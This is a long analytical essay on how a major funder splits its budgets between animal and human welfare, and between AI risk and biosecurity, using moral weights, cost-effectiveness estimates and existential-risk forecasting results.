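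Besides hedonism, Rethink's project assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally in any species. Simnegar tried relaxing both assumptions. The factor of 1,000 falls to 10 if either pleasure and pain make up just 1% of what matters in a human life, or a human's welfare counts 100 times as much as a chicken's simply because it is human. Combining the 1% with a tenfold preference for humans brings the factor down to 1. Simnegar found such views hard to believe, because people in severe pain often judge that it outweighs much else in their lives. In one study, patients with chronic muscle and joint pain preferred a cure with a one-in-five risk of death to living with their condition.

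These discounts look extreme against a factor of 1,000, but less so against the factor of 100 that Simnegar allows for the next campaign. At a factor of 100, a donor reaches a tie by thinking that pleasure and pain are a tenth of what matters and that humans count ten times as much as chickens. Many people probably hold views like these. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on what the next dollar does for chickens, and the funder had different figures for that.

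Simnegar also argued that controversy alone could not be the reason for keeping animals' share below half. Thoughtful people disagree about the danger from AI too, yet Open Philanthropy had given AI risk most of its long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

### The funder's answer

Emily Oehlsen, who led grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied in the comments on Simnegar's post that human and animal work each had its own rough bar, and that the funder had not focused on comparing them directly. She added that the gap between the next animal grant and the next human grant was within a factor of ten in the funder's estimates, which she considered well inside the margin of error.

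She gave several reasons for the difference. The 2016 figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on the first few American cage-free victories, and seven years later the funder had used up many of the best opportunities. A 2019 analysis by Saulius Simcikas had found that corporate campaigns affect between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar, and the funder thought the next dollar would do about a fifth as much as the average in that analysis. The funder's moral weights, based partly on Muehlhauser's work, were lower than Rethink's, and it assumed a narrower range between good and bad experiences. She understood Simnegar's factor of 1,000 to imply that improving a chicken's conditions for about ten months was worth as much as a year of human life.

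A rough calculation shows how much this changes the picture of 2016. A fifth of Simcikas's range is about 2 to 24 chicken-years per dollar. With Karnofsky's 25% improvement, that is worth about 0.5 to 6 full years of hen life. The funder's health bar at the time was about $50 for a year of healthy human life, and $50 would buy between 23 and 300 hen-years. The two causes therefore tie if a hen's weight is between 0.3% and 4% of a human's. These inputs come from separate exercises, so the result could easily be wrong by a large factor. Still, the funder's 1% line now falls within that range, whereas in 2016 it was about a hundred times the weight at which the causes tied. At a weight of one third, hens remain ahead by a factor of roughly 8 to 100.

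Simnegar reminded Oehlsen that Karnofsky had thought a near-tie unlikely, and asked whether Open Philanthropy would move its money if the estimates diverged again. She answered that the funder had not decided whether it should equalise returns between animals and people. She expected it to change the split, after giving staff plenty of notice, if it became confident that it should equalise returns and the differences were large. She declined to publish the weights. In 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's communications staff still called her comment the best summary of the funder's thinking.

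Her answer weakens the original case for a separate bucket, which assumed that the two views had no common unit and that one of them would take the whole budget. A funder that can place the gap within a factor of ten has been using a common unit, however tentatively. When the gap is that small, diminishing returns may justify giving to both causes without appealing to separate worldviews, as Karnofsky's other argument for spreading money suggests. The bucket still protects funding for both animals and people if the estimates shift against either.

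The researcher Carl Shulman, speaking only for himself, gave another reason to distrust Rethink's numbers. He thought Rethink had settled the outcome in advance by fixing the value of a human and expressing every animal's value as a fraction of it, which is the exchange-rate problem again. He also considered it quite possible that moral weight grows with the amount of computation that pleasure and pain influence in a brain, and on some measures an elephant's brain exceeds a fruit fly's by a factor of millions. Rethink's Bob Fischer answered that the team had examined the exchange-rate problem and still thought its method worth developing. He added that a more intelligent animal might need less intense pain, because its intelligence could also help keep it safe. Shulman was mainly criticizing the case for tiny animals, and he said a corrected version of that case would still have considerable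 merit. His objection weakens the case for shrimp and insects more than the case for hens.

### One measure for the whole future

None of this was supposed to matter to long-termists. The human-centric and animal-inclusive versions of long-termism share a bucket and a single measure, the odds of an enlightened, empowered and robust civilisation. Part of the case for combining them is that few long-termists are human-centric. Open Philanthropy's definition of long-termism includes being comfortable with speculative claims about how philanthropy affects the distant future, and someone comfortable with those can hardly reject a chicken's moral weight for being speculative. That leaves long-termists only one of the two grounds for human-centrism, special obligations to humans.

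When asked about this in an online Q&A, Cotra said that the long-termism her colleagues worked with already included animals. This was easy to miss, she explained, because they thought mostly about large numbers of thriving digital minds, which they tended to picture as more like humans than like animals. She also said that the grants did not depend on fine distinctions, such as whether pandemic work would prevent extinction or a lesser collapse, or whether AI alignment work would prevent extinction or turn an acceptable future into a great one.

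The measure runs into trouble if the future contains a great deal of suffering. Imagine a world where every person has a good life, worth 1, and where there are ten farmed animals for each person. Suppose that each animal's life is bad, at −0.5 on the scale of its own species. If an animal has weight *w*, the total per person is

1 − (10 × 0.5 × *w*) = 1 − 5*w*.

A donor who uses a weight of 1% gets a total of 0.95, and so values this world's survival almost as much as a human-centric donor would. A donor who uses a weight of one third gets about −0.67, and so considers the world worse than nothing. The total changes sign at a weight of 20%. Both donors are animal-inclusive by the funder's definition, but the first would pay to make such a future more likely, while the second would pay to change it.

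A future like that doesn't score well on the funder's measure, since a civilisation with miserable farms on such a scale would hardly count as enlightened. But the measure doesn't include a rate at which the two donors could trade a greater chance of survival against a kinder civilisation. Digital minds widen the gap between the donors. Shulman has suggested that very large artificial minds could have much more welfare at stake than humans do. A donor who gives special weight to humans might ignore these minds, while an animal-inclusive donor might think they account for most of the future's value, good or bad.

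The two views can share a budget with little conflict as long as the best available grants reduce the risk of extinction. But research into whether digital minds matter morally has far more appeal under one view than the other. Open Philanthropy's staff became interested in funding this research, and the donors declined.

### What the donors withdrew in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave several "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop entering new causes by default. It said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. The foundation felt overextended and wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders believed in and had time for.

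Open Philanthropy's accompanying note, *An update from Good Ventures*, gave the moral status of digital minds as an example of a new area that staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, written for potential donors to the charity Wild Animal Initiative, reported that Good Ventures would no longer let Open Philanthropy fund work on wild animals. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures …*, a contributor from Rethink Priorities described losing support for work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and probably on digital sentience too. Another funder, the Navigation Fund, had promised to fund Rethink's insect work through 2026, but the other invertebrate and wild-animal projects had no secure funding.

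The budget for farm animals covered different work but stayed the same size overall, and money freed within it was to go to other farm animal work. The 1% line explains part of the new boundary, since it mentions fish, birds and mammals but not shrimp or insects. It can't explain the exclusion of wild animals, because a donor who gives birds 1% of a human's moral weight has no moral reason to leave out wild birds.

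Moskovitz gave mostly non-financial reasons. He said that he spent some energy on nearly every cause he funded, and found this hard to justify where he lacked conviction. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time but was not yet convinced was a better use of effort than work on chickens, cows or pigs. He also feared that work on digital minds would lead the public to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, which he saw as one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

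These are understandable reasons for a donor, but they fit badly with the picture of each bucket as a person spending their own share according to their own values. An animal-inclusive person with a budget would decide for themselves whether the money was better spent on shrimp or hens. In 2024 the donors decided, partly for reasons unrelated to how much the grants would help animals.

By October 2025, Good Ventures was again open to recommendations in one area it had excluded, digital minds, and Open Philanthropy was still working out which part of the organisation should handle them.

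### Farm animals in 2026

Coefficient Giving now has a named fund for farm animal welfare. Lewis Bollard leads it, and in 2015 he was the first person the organisation hired to work on farm animals full time, according to its staff profile *Lewis Bollard*. The fund supports near-termist, animal-inclusive giving, though the funder has not always presented this work separately. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Cool Things Our Global Health and Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2024* listed a new British retail standard, expected to improve conditions for 350 million chickens, alongside malaria vaccines and work on lead poisoning.

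The fund still covers a wide range of animals. In a call for proposals, Coefficient Giving offered about $7 million for technology to reduce the suffering of fish during capture and slaughter. It estimated that people slaughter over 100 billion farmed fish a year and reliably stun only about 0.5% of them first.

Spending on people has meanwhile grown very fast. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the total promised to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion. To keep the 17 to 83 ratio that Simnegar counted, the funder would have to give animals about $920 million over those three years, even before counting its other spending on people. The comparison Oehlsen was asked about has also changed. The funder halved its bar for health grants in July 2026, so its last dollar for people began to do about half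 as much good. Unless the bar for animal grants fell too, the last dollar for animals became about twice as effective relative to the last dollar for people.

Other donors may change the balance before the funder does. Bollard wrote in his August 2026 newsletter that people newly rich from AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help factory-farmed animals, and that many planned to give much more. Beyond Cage Free quotes the newsletter in its open letter to the AI industry, *An action plan for a plant based future* (2026).

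## Why AI risk and biosecurity share a budget

Open Philanthropy listed AI risk and biosecurity together before it had worked out its theory of worldviews. In 2018 it placed both in a category based on a moral view about the long-term future, and in 2023 it dropped that view from the name of the category. It kept the two causes together throughout, but its reason for doing so changed.

### A research category

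Open Philanthropy sorted the candidates for its first causes by type. By 2014 it felt ready to commit money to two types, US policy issues and global catastrophic risks (GCRs), partly because its staff had learned how to investigate them. It reviewed its GCR work in a 2015 update. The staff looked for risks that could massively disrupt civilisation within the next century, and for useful preparations that nobody else was funding. They could apply both tests without taking a view about people living thousands of years from now.

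An early researcher described the method in 80,000 Hours' *We are not worried enough about the next pandemic* (2017). The researcher first read up quickly on many areas, then asked experts what more philanthropy could do in each. The staff compared the risks by importance, tractability and crowdedness, which roughly mean how much is at stake, how far money can help and how much others already spend.

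Biosecurity, which covers natural pandemics, accidental releases of pathogens and biological weapons, came first. Governments spent a great deal on it and philanthropists very little, so a donor might be able to steer public money. Some of the work would help against both ordinary and engineered outbreaks. The field was complex enough to need a specialist, and hiring one became the funder's highest priority in this area.

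Open Philanthropy put AI in the second tier, alongside geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) and geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. It did so because it was unsure what there was to fund, even though it considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It had paused its investigation of AI to wait for a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies. After the conference, a wide range of experts signed an open letter on AI's benefits and risks, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to research. Open Philanthropy's staff came away convinced that the cause was important, but unsure what gaps Musk's money would leave.

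In 2015, AI risk and biosecurity didn't seem an obvious pair in practice. Biosecurity needed its own specialist, while AI seemed better suited to generalists who would look for outstanding grants across several risks.

AI soon became a higher priority. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, within 20 years. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this estimate was an important part of the case for making AI a focus area and giving it extra attention from senior staff. By 2021 she was calling AI and biosecurity "the big two". The funder had looked at climate change from a long-termist perspective and found it substantially less promising than either.

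### One moral view over both causes

In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy gave the group a new basis, the long-termist concern with civilisation's prospects. It thought that reducing GCRs was some of the most promising work by this standard, but said that one could also argue on the same grounds for work on international peace or on better decision-making in general. Biosecurity would be one of several options for funding from a long-termist bucket.

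This moral view affects how much a catastrophe matters, and it depends on more than the belief that future people count. Cotra explained that a long future on Earth, with risks much like today's, might not be enough to make preventing extinction the top priority. If the risk of extinction stays at 10% in every century, a civilisation that survives this one will last nine more on average. If the risk instead falls to almost nothing once people have spread into space, preventing extinction now could add millions of centuries. Cotra's colleagues considered this second possibility a pretty important part of the case for long-termism.

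This reasoning supports work on AI risk and biosecurity in the same way, because a surviving civilisation is worth the same whether the threat was AI or a pathogen. A long-termist comparing two grants can therefore leave out the size of the future and ask only which grant reduces risk more.

### When "Longtermism" became "Global Catastrophic Risks"

In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". It explained in a footnote to its 2024 annual letter that AI risk and biorisk "aren't only 'long-term' issues", since both could threaten many lives in the near future. Forecasts by its staff supported this. In 2021 Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2055, well within the 50 years over which near-termists judge a grant.

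The old name described a reason for giving, and the new one describes a kind of harm. The causes and the teams could stay the same, but the two principles don't always rank grants in the same order. Imagine two grants of equal size:

- One lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people by one percentage point, which saves a million lives on average.
- The other lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.005 percentage points, which saves 400,000 of the 8 billion people now alive on average.

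A donor who counts deaths among living people prefers the pandemic grant. A long-termist who expects civilisation to recover from such a pandemic prefers the extinction grant, because extinction also prevents all future lives. Both harms are global catastrophes, so the new name doesn't settle which grant is better.

It is also doubtful that a kind of harm can be a worldview. Karnofsky's 2016 definition combines a set of debatable beliefs with the kind of giving they favour. In his examples, reducing GCRs is a kind of giving that a worldview might recommend. Strictly speaking, then, "global catastrophic risks" refers to what a worldview leads to rather than the worldview itself.

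AI risk and biosecurity can be grouped under one worldview if we read the term more loosely, so that people can share a worldview for different reasons. A long-termist and a near-termist who both want to prevent engineered pandemics could then share one. But by that standard almost any cause would have its own worldview, including malaria prevention, since some debatable set of beliefs favours it over everything else.

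A category defined by a harm is also easy to stretch. Open Philanthropy later renamed its AI programme too, from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". It said that the vast majority of its AI grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes, but that some of the most promising opportunities might lie in securing AI's benefits. It added that such work could be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes, but thought a clearer name would serve people better. If a missed benefit counts as a catastrophe, the category excludes very little. This is not a problem for long-termism, because making a good future better and preventing a terrible one both improve civilisation's prospects.

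### The argument for one budget

The funder's statements over the years supply an argument for grouping the two causes, with four premises:

1. One measure, risk reduced per dollar, covers both causes.
2. People who rank the two causes differently disagree mainly about facts.
3. The funder can hold grants in both causes to a single bar.
4. The two causes draw on the same staff, grantees and efforts to build up a field.

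If the first three premises hold, separate budgets for the two causes would not protect any moral view. They would only keep money in the less effective cause whenever the two funding bars diverged. If the fourth premise also holds, separate budgets would be inconvenient too.

The first premise is strong for long-termists. Cotra described buying "points of x-risk reduction per dollar". X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. The premise is somewhat weaker after 2023, because people who care about GCRs for different reasons may want to count different things, as the two imaginary grants show.

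The second premise fits most of the disagreement. Two staff members may disagree about whether to fund AI or biosecurity because they expect the same AI grant to reduce existential risk by very different amounts, but they have the same goal. Their dispute therefore belongs within one budget, as would a dispute over whether a vaccine will work.

Some of the disagreement is about method, however. Cotra compared two kinds of long-termist grant: funding better vaccine manufacturing, where the funder can defer to experts and watch the results come in, and funding an unproven newcomer to study machine learning in the hope of AI safety research later. In the second case, the funder has no settled body of experts to rely on, may wait a long time to learn whether the grant worked, and runs more risk of fooling itself. She said the organisation was moving towards perhaps 10 or 20 buckets of giving,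 each with an estimate in its own units and a discussion of such drawbacks. Staff would accept more of them where the estimated results were better.

Sorting long-termist grants by how well they can be checked would split biosecurity itself rather than separate it from AI. Vaccine factories and bunkers are both defences against pandemics, but by Cotra's account they sit at opposite ends of the scale, with AI training somewhere between them. She gave building bunkers in case of a biological or nuclear disaster as an example of giving with even worse feedback than AI training.

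The evidence on staff and grantees is mixed. Biosecurity was a large field, but few people in it focused on the worst biological catastrophes, and few people anywhere worked on AI safety. In both causes, the funder had to persuade potential grantees that such extreme risks were worth working on. A capacity-building programme served both causes by paying for education, career changes and research mentoring. After FTX collapsed, the same programme led the search for grantees who had lost their funding and were worth supporting, and found strong opportunities across the GCR portfolio. A single managing director oversaw the portfolio.

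But few people were expert in both causes. In 2021 Cotra described the organisation as very siloed, with two or three people thinking about biosecurity and only one of them deeply. Staff deferred to each other across major areas more than she thought ideal. So most of the people who understood one cause well had to rely on colleagues' judgement about the other, which makes the two harder to compare, even in a common unit. Shared recruitment is a good reason for a common field-building team but a weaker one for a common budget, since two budgets could both contribute to that team.

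### Comparing the last dollar in each cause

The third premise depends on comparing the least effective grant the funder expects to make in each cause. In 2021, Cotra said that AI risk was then the more cost-effective cause, but that the last dollar spent on it would probably do less good than spending on biosecurity could.

Diminishing returns reconcile them, because the best AI grants would run out if AI received all the money. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a cause buys the same further cut in risk, and that a doubling buys three times as much in AI as in biosecurity. If the funder has spent *A* dollars on AI and *B* on biosecurity, the next dollar is worth

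3/*A* in AI and 1/*B* in biosecurity.

These are equal when *A* = 3*B*, so a funder that applies one bar to both gives AI three quarters of the money and biosecurity one quarter, without needing to protect a share for either. If the ratio were 10,000 to 1, as in the early comparison of hens with bed nets, the weaker cause would get about 0.01% of the money. A shared budget supports both causes only if the ratio is fairly small.

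The funder tried to estimate how much good its last dollar would do. For near-termist giving, GiveDirectly set an obvious minimum, because it gives cash to very poor people and could absorb almost any sum. Cotra looked for a long-termist equivalent and chose biosecurity, because biological research is expensive and already employs many people. The AI field was so small that the staff worried about finding anyone to fund.

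Her model imagined spending billions of dollars on faster detection, vaccines and treatments for new pathogens. It assumed that civilisation will eventually be able to stop outbreaks quickly, and that the money would bring this ability forward, say from 2041 to 2040. The benefit is then some fraction of one year's existential risk from biology. The result was roughly $200 trillion per world saved, a little under two years of the whole world's economic output. At that price, $10 billion lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by

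$10 billion ÷ $200 trillion = 0.005%,

or one in 20,000.

Cotra meant this as a conservative figure, since the funder expected to spread its money over several causes and thought AI was more cost-effective. She had only just begun an estimate for AI. For that, she planned to look for about ten projects that might each absorb a tenth of the money and give a best guess of their value, whereas the biosecurity estimate relied on one large project that could safely absorb all of it. The two figures would not have been directly comparable, because one was a floor and the other would be a best guess. In 2021, then, the claim that AI was more cost-effective rested on the staff's judgement rather than on published estimates for both causes.

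Cotra still used the biosecurity estimate to judge whether the long-termist bucket as a whole could spend all the funder's money well if it had to. This mattered because a worldview that gained nothing from a larger budget would have a weaker claim to one. The estimate was evidence that the bucket could use the money, and because the causes were grouped, it strengthened the case for a bucket that also paid for AI work.

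The comparison also depends on timing. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier than that, nobody would know what problems to prepare for, and later the field might have plenty of money from others. A funder may spend its last dollar many years from now, so it has to weigh a biosecurity grant today against AI grants it could make later. A forecast about AI can therefore change which pandemic grants it funds now.

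By 2024 Open Philanthropy was applying one funding bar to all its global catastrophic risk spending. It planned to roughly double that spending over the next few years if it could find enough good grants. It estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by about 50% a year, though the growth might have been slowing. If growth stopped, it would have to lower the bar or move money to another portfolio, and it had not decided which.

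Cotra's figure also shows what the 2023 renaming did to the line between this portfolio and global health. Take a donor who cares only about people now alive, and assume that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them. At $200 trillion per world saved, a life costs

$200 trillion ÷ 8 billion = $25,000.

If each person has 40 healthy years left, that is $625 per healthy year. The biosecurity project falls short of the funder's old health bar, about $50 per healthy year, by a factor of roughly 12, and of the new one, about $100, by a factor of roughly 6. The calculation leaves out the ordinary pandemics that the same spending would make less severe, and the funder believed it had better grants available, especially in AI. A GCR grant 12 times as good as this floor would match the old health bar without counting future people.

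Such a donor measures both GCR grants and health grants in healthy years, so doubts about method can still explain the separate budgets, but deep differences in values can't. The health figure comes from decades of trials, while the $625 figure comes from a guess about disasters that have never happened. The renaming mostly doesn't affect the case for keeping AI and biosecurity together, but it removes much of the original reason for separating them from malaria nets.

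### Where the two threats meet

In 2015 the funder described AI risk as the unintended consequences of advances in AI, and biosecurity as a matter of pandemics, accidents and weapons, without linking the two. In 2026 the funder, Coefficient Giving, named two links in its call for biosecurity proposals. AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop biological weapons, and highly capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. Its grantees had earlier disagreed about the first danger. One group found that language models could help people with little training develop pathogens, while the research institute RAND reported that the models of the time did not add to the risk.

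AI risk and biosecurity overlap only partly. The call also warned of mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Well-meaning scientists could create them without help from AI. Many of the dangers people fear from AI, such as losing control of it, need not involve biology.

Where the threats overlap, a shared budget makes it easier to fund projects that serve both causes. Suppose that a project to keep AI models from helping with biological weapons does two units of good by lowering biological risk and two more by improving AI safeguards in general. If a project must do at least three units of good to be funded, an AI team that counts only the AI benefits would reject it, and so would a biosecurity team that counts only the biological ones. A team with a joint budget would count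 all four units and fund it. Two separate teams could also agree to split the cost, but each would have to notice the project and persuade the other.

The call for proposals still used the term "existential risk" three years after the funder removed long-termism from the portfolio's name. The biosecurity team, at least, still seems to have the concern that first justified the shared budget.

### Worldview, portfolio and fund

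Three kinds of boundary are easy to confuse here, and AI and biosecurity are not on the same side of all of them.

| Boundary | What it separates | AI risk and biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Worldview | Sets of beliefs that favour different kinds of giving | Together since 2018 |
| Portfolio | Top-level shares of the funder's money | Together, under "Longtermism" and then "Global Catastrophic Risks" |
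| Fund | Teams that each make their own grants | Separate |

In 2026 the AI fund is called Navigating Transformative AI, and the biosecurity fund is called Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness. A third fund supports work that falls outside both or cuts across them, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. The third fund has given over $400 million for academic research, career changes and field-building, including support for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Work shared by AI and biosecurity was once a reason for a common budget, and it now has its own team and grants.

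Separate funds can still share a budget. A funder could set one GCR total and let the three teams compete for it under a common bar, or it could settle each team's budget directly with its donors. Until at least 2024, the split between GCRs and global health and wellbeing was decided at the portfolio level. Open Philanthropy's staff had begun a review in late 2022 to advise Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz on that split, and they expected to revisit it before the end of 2026.

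Coefficient Giving has not explained publicly how it sets the budgets of its AI, biosecurity and GCR Opportunities funds, or whether the three funds still share a common GCR budget. The biosecurity team expected to direct over $100 million in grants in 2026, and said it wanted to spend more and faster because the dangers were becoming more urgent. This does not show who approved the larger budget or what other spending it displaced. Berger mentioned zero-sum decisions "across worldviews and funds", which suggests that funds compete for money but does not show whether the AI and biosecurity funds compete mainly with each other.

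In health, the funder now seems to make some spending decisions for the whole area and others for much narrower purposes. *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) still treated global health and wellbeing as one area of giving, with its own temporary surge in spending. But of the $3.5 billion that Reid announced in November 2026, the funder and Good Ventures set aside $2 billion for malaria alone. A fund can also have its own donors. Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a fund to help poorer countries adapt to cuts in health aid, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor.

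Money can also move between the two sides. In October 2026 the funder pledged future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Any gains from those investments would then pay for bed nets, although the investments belong to the two causes in the GCR group.

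How the budgets are set matters most when one team wants to grow. If the GCR total is fixed, an extra $50 million for biosecurity has to come from AI work, GCR Opportunities, or savings meant for them. If each fund makes its own case to the donors, the $50 million could come from health grants, or from money that Tuna and Moskovitz would otherwise keep for later.

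## The case for separate AI and biosecurity budgets

Some donors would fund pandemic prevention but don't trust the reasoning behind much AI safety work. Offering them a lower probability of an AI disaster doesn't help, because they object to how people estimate such probabilities. In 2018 Open Philanthropy treated a similar objection as a reason to give near-termists their own bucket. The same objection might justify dividing the catastrophic-risk budget.

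Two of the four criteria for a separate worldview give little support for separate AI and biosecurity budgets. AI and biosecurity lead to different grants, but so do bed nets and work on lead poisoning, which share a bucket. Swamping is also a much smaller problem than it was in 2018. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the typical participant thought extinction from AI was between 3 and 40 times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, whereas the early comparison of hens with bed nets gave a ratio of 10,000. The case for a split therefore depends on the two kinds of incommensurability, which are a dispute about method and a dispute about how much worse extinction is than a disaster that most people survive.

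### Trusting pandemics more than AI

The long-termist cases for reducing AI risk and for biosecurity both include a guess about how large and how good the distant future might be, so a donor who rejects that guess for one cause has to reject it for the other.

Pandemics have happened many times, but the case for funding work on AI risk depends on further guesses about how machines more capable than today's would behave and how they could kill or overpower billions of people. A donor could care a great deal about future generations and still reject these guesses.

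When Chappell proposed his three buckets, he called pandemic preparedness, in passing, far more robust than AI risk work but lower in expected value. A budget that simply follows expected value will favour AI risk work, despite its being less robust, until the best grants in that area run out. Chappell also saw a possible case for separating "moderate" from "extreme" speculativeness, which might put the two causes in different buckets.

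The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shows how differently people reason about the two risks. The institute recruited 89 "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts, 14 of them on biological risk. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and wrote up their reasons, and good arguments could win prizes. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the institute scored long-range answers partly by how well participants predicted each other's answers.

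Teams forecasting natural pandemics began with history, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* They most often put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity at about 0.3%. Over the 78 years to 2100, that gives

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 ≈ 21%.

Most forecasters then lowered the figure because medicine has improved. The median was about 4% among superforecasters and 8% among biorisk experts.

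Forecasters had no comparable starting point for AI. Hadshar summarised the teams' arguments and described disputes over whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether it would have any incentive to harm people, and whether people would give it control of critical systems.

So far this supports a split, but natural pandemics are not the main reason long-termists fund biosecurity. The superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 0.0018% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the biorisk experts gave 0.01%. Both groups worry more about engineered pathogens, for which there is little historical record. Most forecasters found no past cases to count for most of the questions about biological weapons, and Williams knew of no suspected attack that had killed 100,000 people.

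Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, also moves from history to speculation in *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks*. It begins with the Black Death, the 1918 flu and COVID-19, then argues that malicious people could "out-engineer evolution" and threaten humanity's existence. This may well be right, but we can't establish it from past plagues.

A donor who strictly distrusts speculation would therefore fund ordinary pandemic preparedness, which a global health budget could also fund, but not defences against extinction-level pathogens or most AI work. That would split biosecurity in two. Sorting grants by how easily the funder can check their results would create a similar split.

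### What the tournament found

The institute worried that a detailed discussion of catastrophic pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so it asked about them only in separate surveys that collected no written reasons. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that about 10% or more of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes a fall in the population to under 5,000.

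| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about both AI and engineered pathogens, but they discounted the risk from pathogens more heavily. Their estimate of the probability of extinction was about an eighth of the experts' estimate for AI and a hundredth for engineered pathogens. If distrust of speculation mainly affected AI, the more sceptical group should have discounted AI more.

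The hundredfold gap rests on seven experts, so it could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* provides better evidence. It reports that participants in a forecasting tournament who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had defended its 2018 splits partly by arguing that most people fall into one camp or the other. The tournament suggests that, for AI and biosecurity, the camps are people who take extreme risks seriously in general and people who don't. Some donors surely accept the risk of engineered pandemics but reject AI risk, though they may not be common.

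The experts weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts probably already knew the arguments for extreme risks.

### How much worse extinction is

The second argument for a split depends on values. Two donors can accept every number in the superforecasters' column and still rank the risks differently. If one counts deaths and treats all catastrophes alike, AI and pathogens look about equally dangerous, since the chance of a catastrophe is 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for engineered and natural pathogens combined. A donor who cares mostly about whether humanity has a future would worry much more about AI, because by the same forecasts it is about 32 times as likely as pathogens to cause extinction.

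To see how the comparison changes, let *W* be the number of survivable catastrophes that would be as bad as one extinction. Each risk then scores

(chance of a catastrophe that people survive) + *W* × (chance of extinction).

| *W* | AI score | Biological score | AI relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 382 | 13.6 | 28 |

A donor who counts only deaths would use a *W* of about 10, because extinction kills everyone and a catastrophe near the threshold kills about a tenth of people. A long-termist would use a much larger *W*.

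AI scores higher in every row, but the scores measure the size of the danger, and a donor also needs to know how much a grant can reduce it. Suppose donors agree on all the facts, including that a dollar removes five times as large a share of biological risk as of AI risk. The donor with a *W* of 10 should fund biosecurity, which at that value of *W* does about 1.7 times as much good per dollar as AI work. The donor with a *W* of 1,000 should fund AI work, which does more than five times as much good per dollar as biosecurity.

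This is a real conflict of values, but it disappears under the experts' median forecasts. AI then scores about three times as high as biology whatever the value of *W*, because the experts thought engineered pathogens were at least as likely as AI to turn a catastrophe into extinction. So the argument depends on the superforecasters being right about how likely a catastrophic engineered pandemic is to cause extinction.

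The case for separate budgets also supports a different boundary. Because the donors disagree about extinction, the natural remedy is to give one budget to those who count deaths and another to those who care mainly about the long-term future. Either budget could fund both causes. Donors who count deaths might pay to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, and long-termists might pay to stop anyone creating mirror bacteria. Open Philanthropy had a budget for long-termists until it renamed the portfolio in 2023, and it had already said in 2018 that large enough reductions in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for the current generation's sake alone.

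One conflict of values is specific to AI. Everyone agrees that a plague that kills a billion people is a disaster, but donors could disagree permanently about whether it would be a disaster for machines to take charge without killing anyone. The answer depends on what the machines are like and whether their lives have value. The tournament's definitions count only deaths, so they exclude such a future. The philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, quoted by Hadshar, includes anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2120 at 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Disagreement about machines taking charge could justify a separate budget for work on AI's place in the future, though most efforts to keep AI from harming people would appeal to both sides.

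### Forecasts since the tournament

AI has since progressed much faster than the participants expected. Among the forecasts reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the clearest miss was in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%.

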